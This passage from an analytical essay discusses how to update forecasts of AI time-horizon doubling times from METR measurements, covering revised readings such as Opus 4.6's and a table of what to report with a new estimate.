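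Both complaints can be true of a forecaster who ignores several moderate surprises and then makes one large revision. A replay would show this as a run of positive surprises followed by an overshoot. The fix is to react somewhat more to each reading, rather than strongly to the latest one.

### Striking readings that did not last

A rule also has to work when measurements are later revised. METR published its first figure for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and cut it by 17% on 3 March. This cut of 0.27 doublings removed 40% of the gap between the first figure and the four-model line. Before the revision, a commenter under *METR time horizons* had observed that Opus 4.6 was on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80% success, which was a warning sign that the first figure might be too high.

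The METR reply under *You're gonna need a bigger boat* went further and accepted that Opus 4.6's real 50% horizon was too long for METR to measure accurately. METR gave a similar warning with the Mythos Preview result.

Revisions sometimes go up, as GPT-5's did from 138 minutes to 214, so discounting every high reading by a fixed amount would be a mistake. A replay can be used to measure how far first readings typically move, so that this movement can be included in the noise. It can also show whether a rule would have recovered when METR corrected a figure. A rule that recomputes the trend from the current data recovers automatically. A forecaster who adjusted a doubling time by judgement has to remember how much of the adjustment came from the old figure.

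### What to report with a new doubling time

No replay of past releases is yet long enough to settle on one rule, so anyone who publishes a new doubling time should give readers what they need to apply their own rule. The example below does this for Opus 4.6, using the five-model fit.

| What to report | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| The reading and its version | 719 minutes, corrected on 3 March 2026; first published as about 870 |
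| Doubling time without and with the newest point | 120 days without, 109 with |
| Range across the reading's interval | 154 days at 5 hours, 70 days at 66 hours |
| Start date, and whether it was fixed in advance | February 2025, chosen after the reading was known. A 2023 start gives 131 days without the point and 125 with it; a 2024 start gives 90 and 91 |
| Shapes considered | Straight line, quadratic, and a curve on which each doubling takes a tenth less time. The data can't separate the straight line from the accelerating curve |
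| Next readings that would change the conclusion | For a model released in early May 2026, less than 13 hours would return the doubling time to 120 days or more, and more than 27 hours would bring it below 100 |

The start date is the weakest entry because it was not fixed in advance, so it has to be listed with the results for other start dates. The full 11-day speed-up appears only when the trend line begins in 2025.

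For the last row, the five-model line predicts 19 hours for early May, and with a sixth model on that date the gain is 0.57 doublings a year per doubling of surprise. A surprise of about half a doubling in either direction is therefore enough to reach one of the thresholds. A surprise of that size is smaller than the measurement error for Opus 4.6, so a single reading beyond a threshold would justify recomputing the trend but not announcing a change of pace.

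METR's suite could not have reliably measured a 27-hour horizon anyway. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April, the five-model line predicted a horizon of 15.7 hours for that date, and METR could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours.
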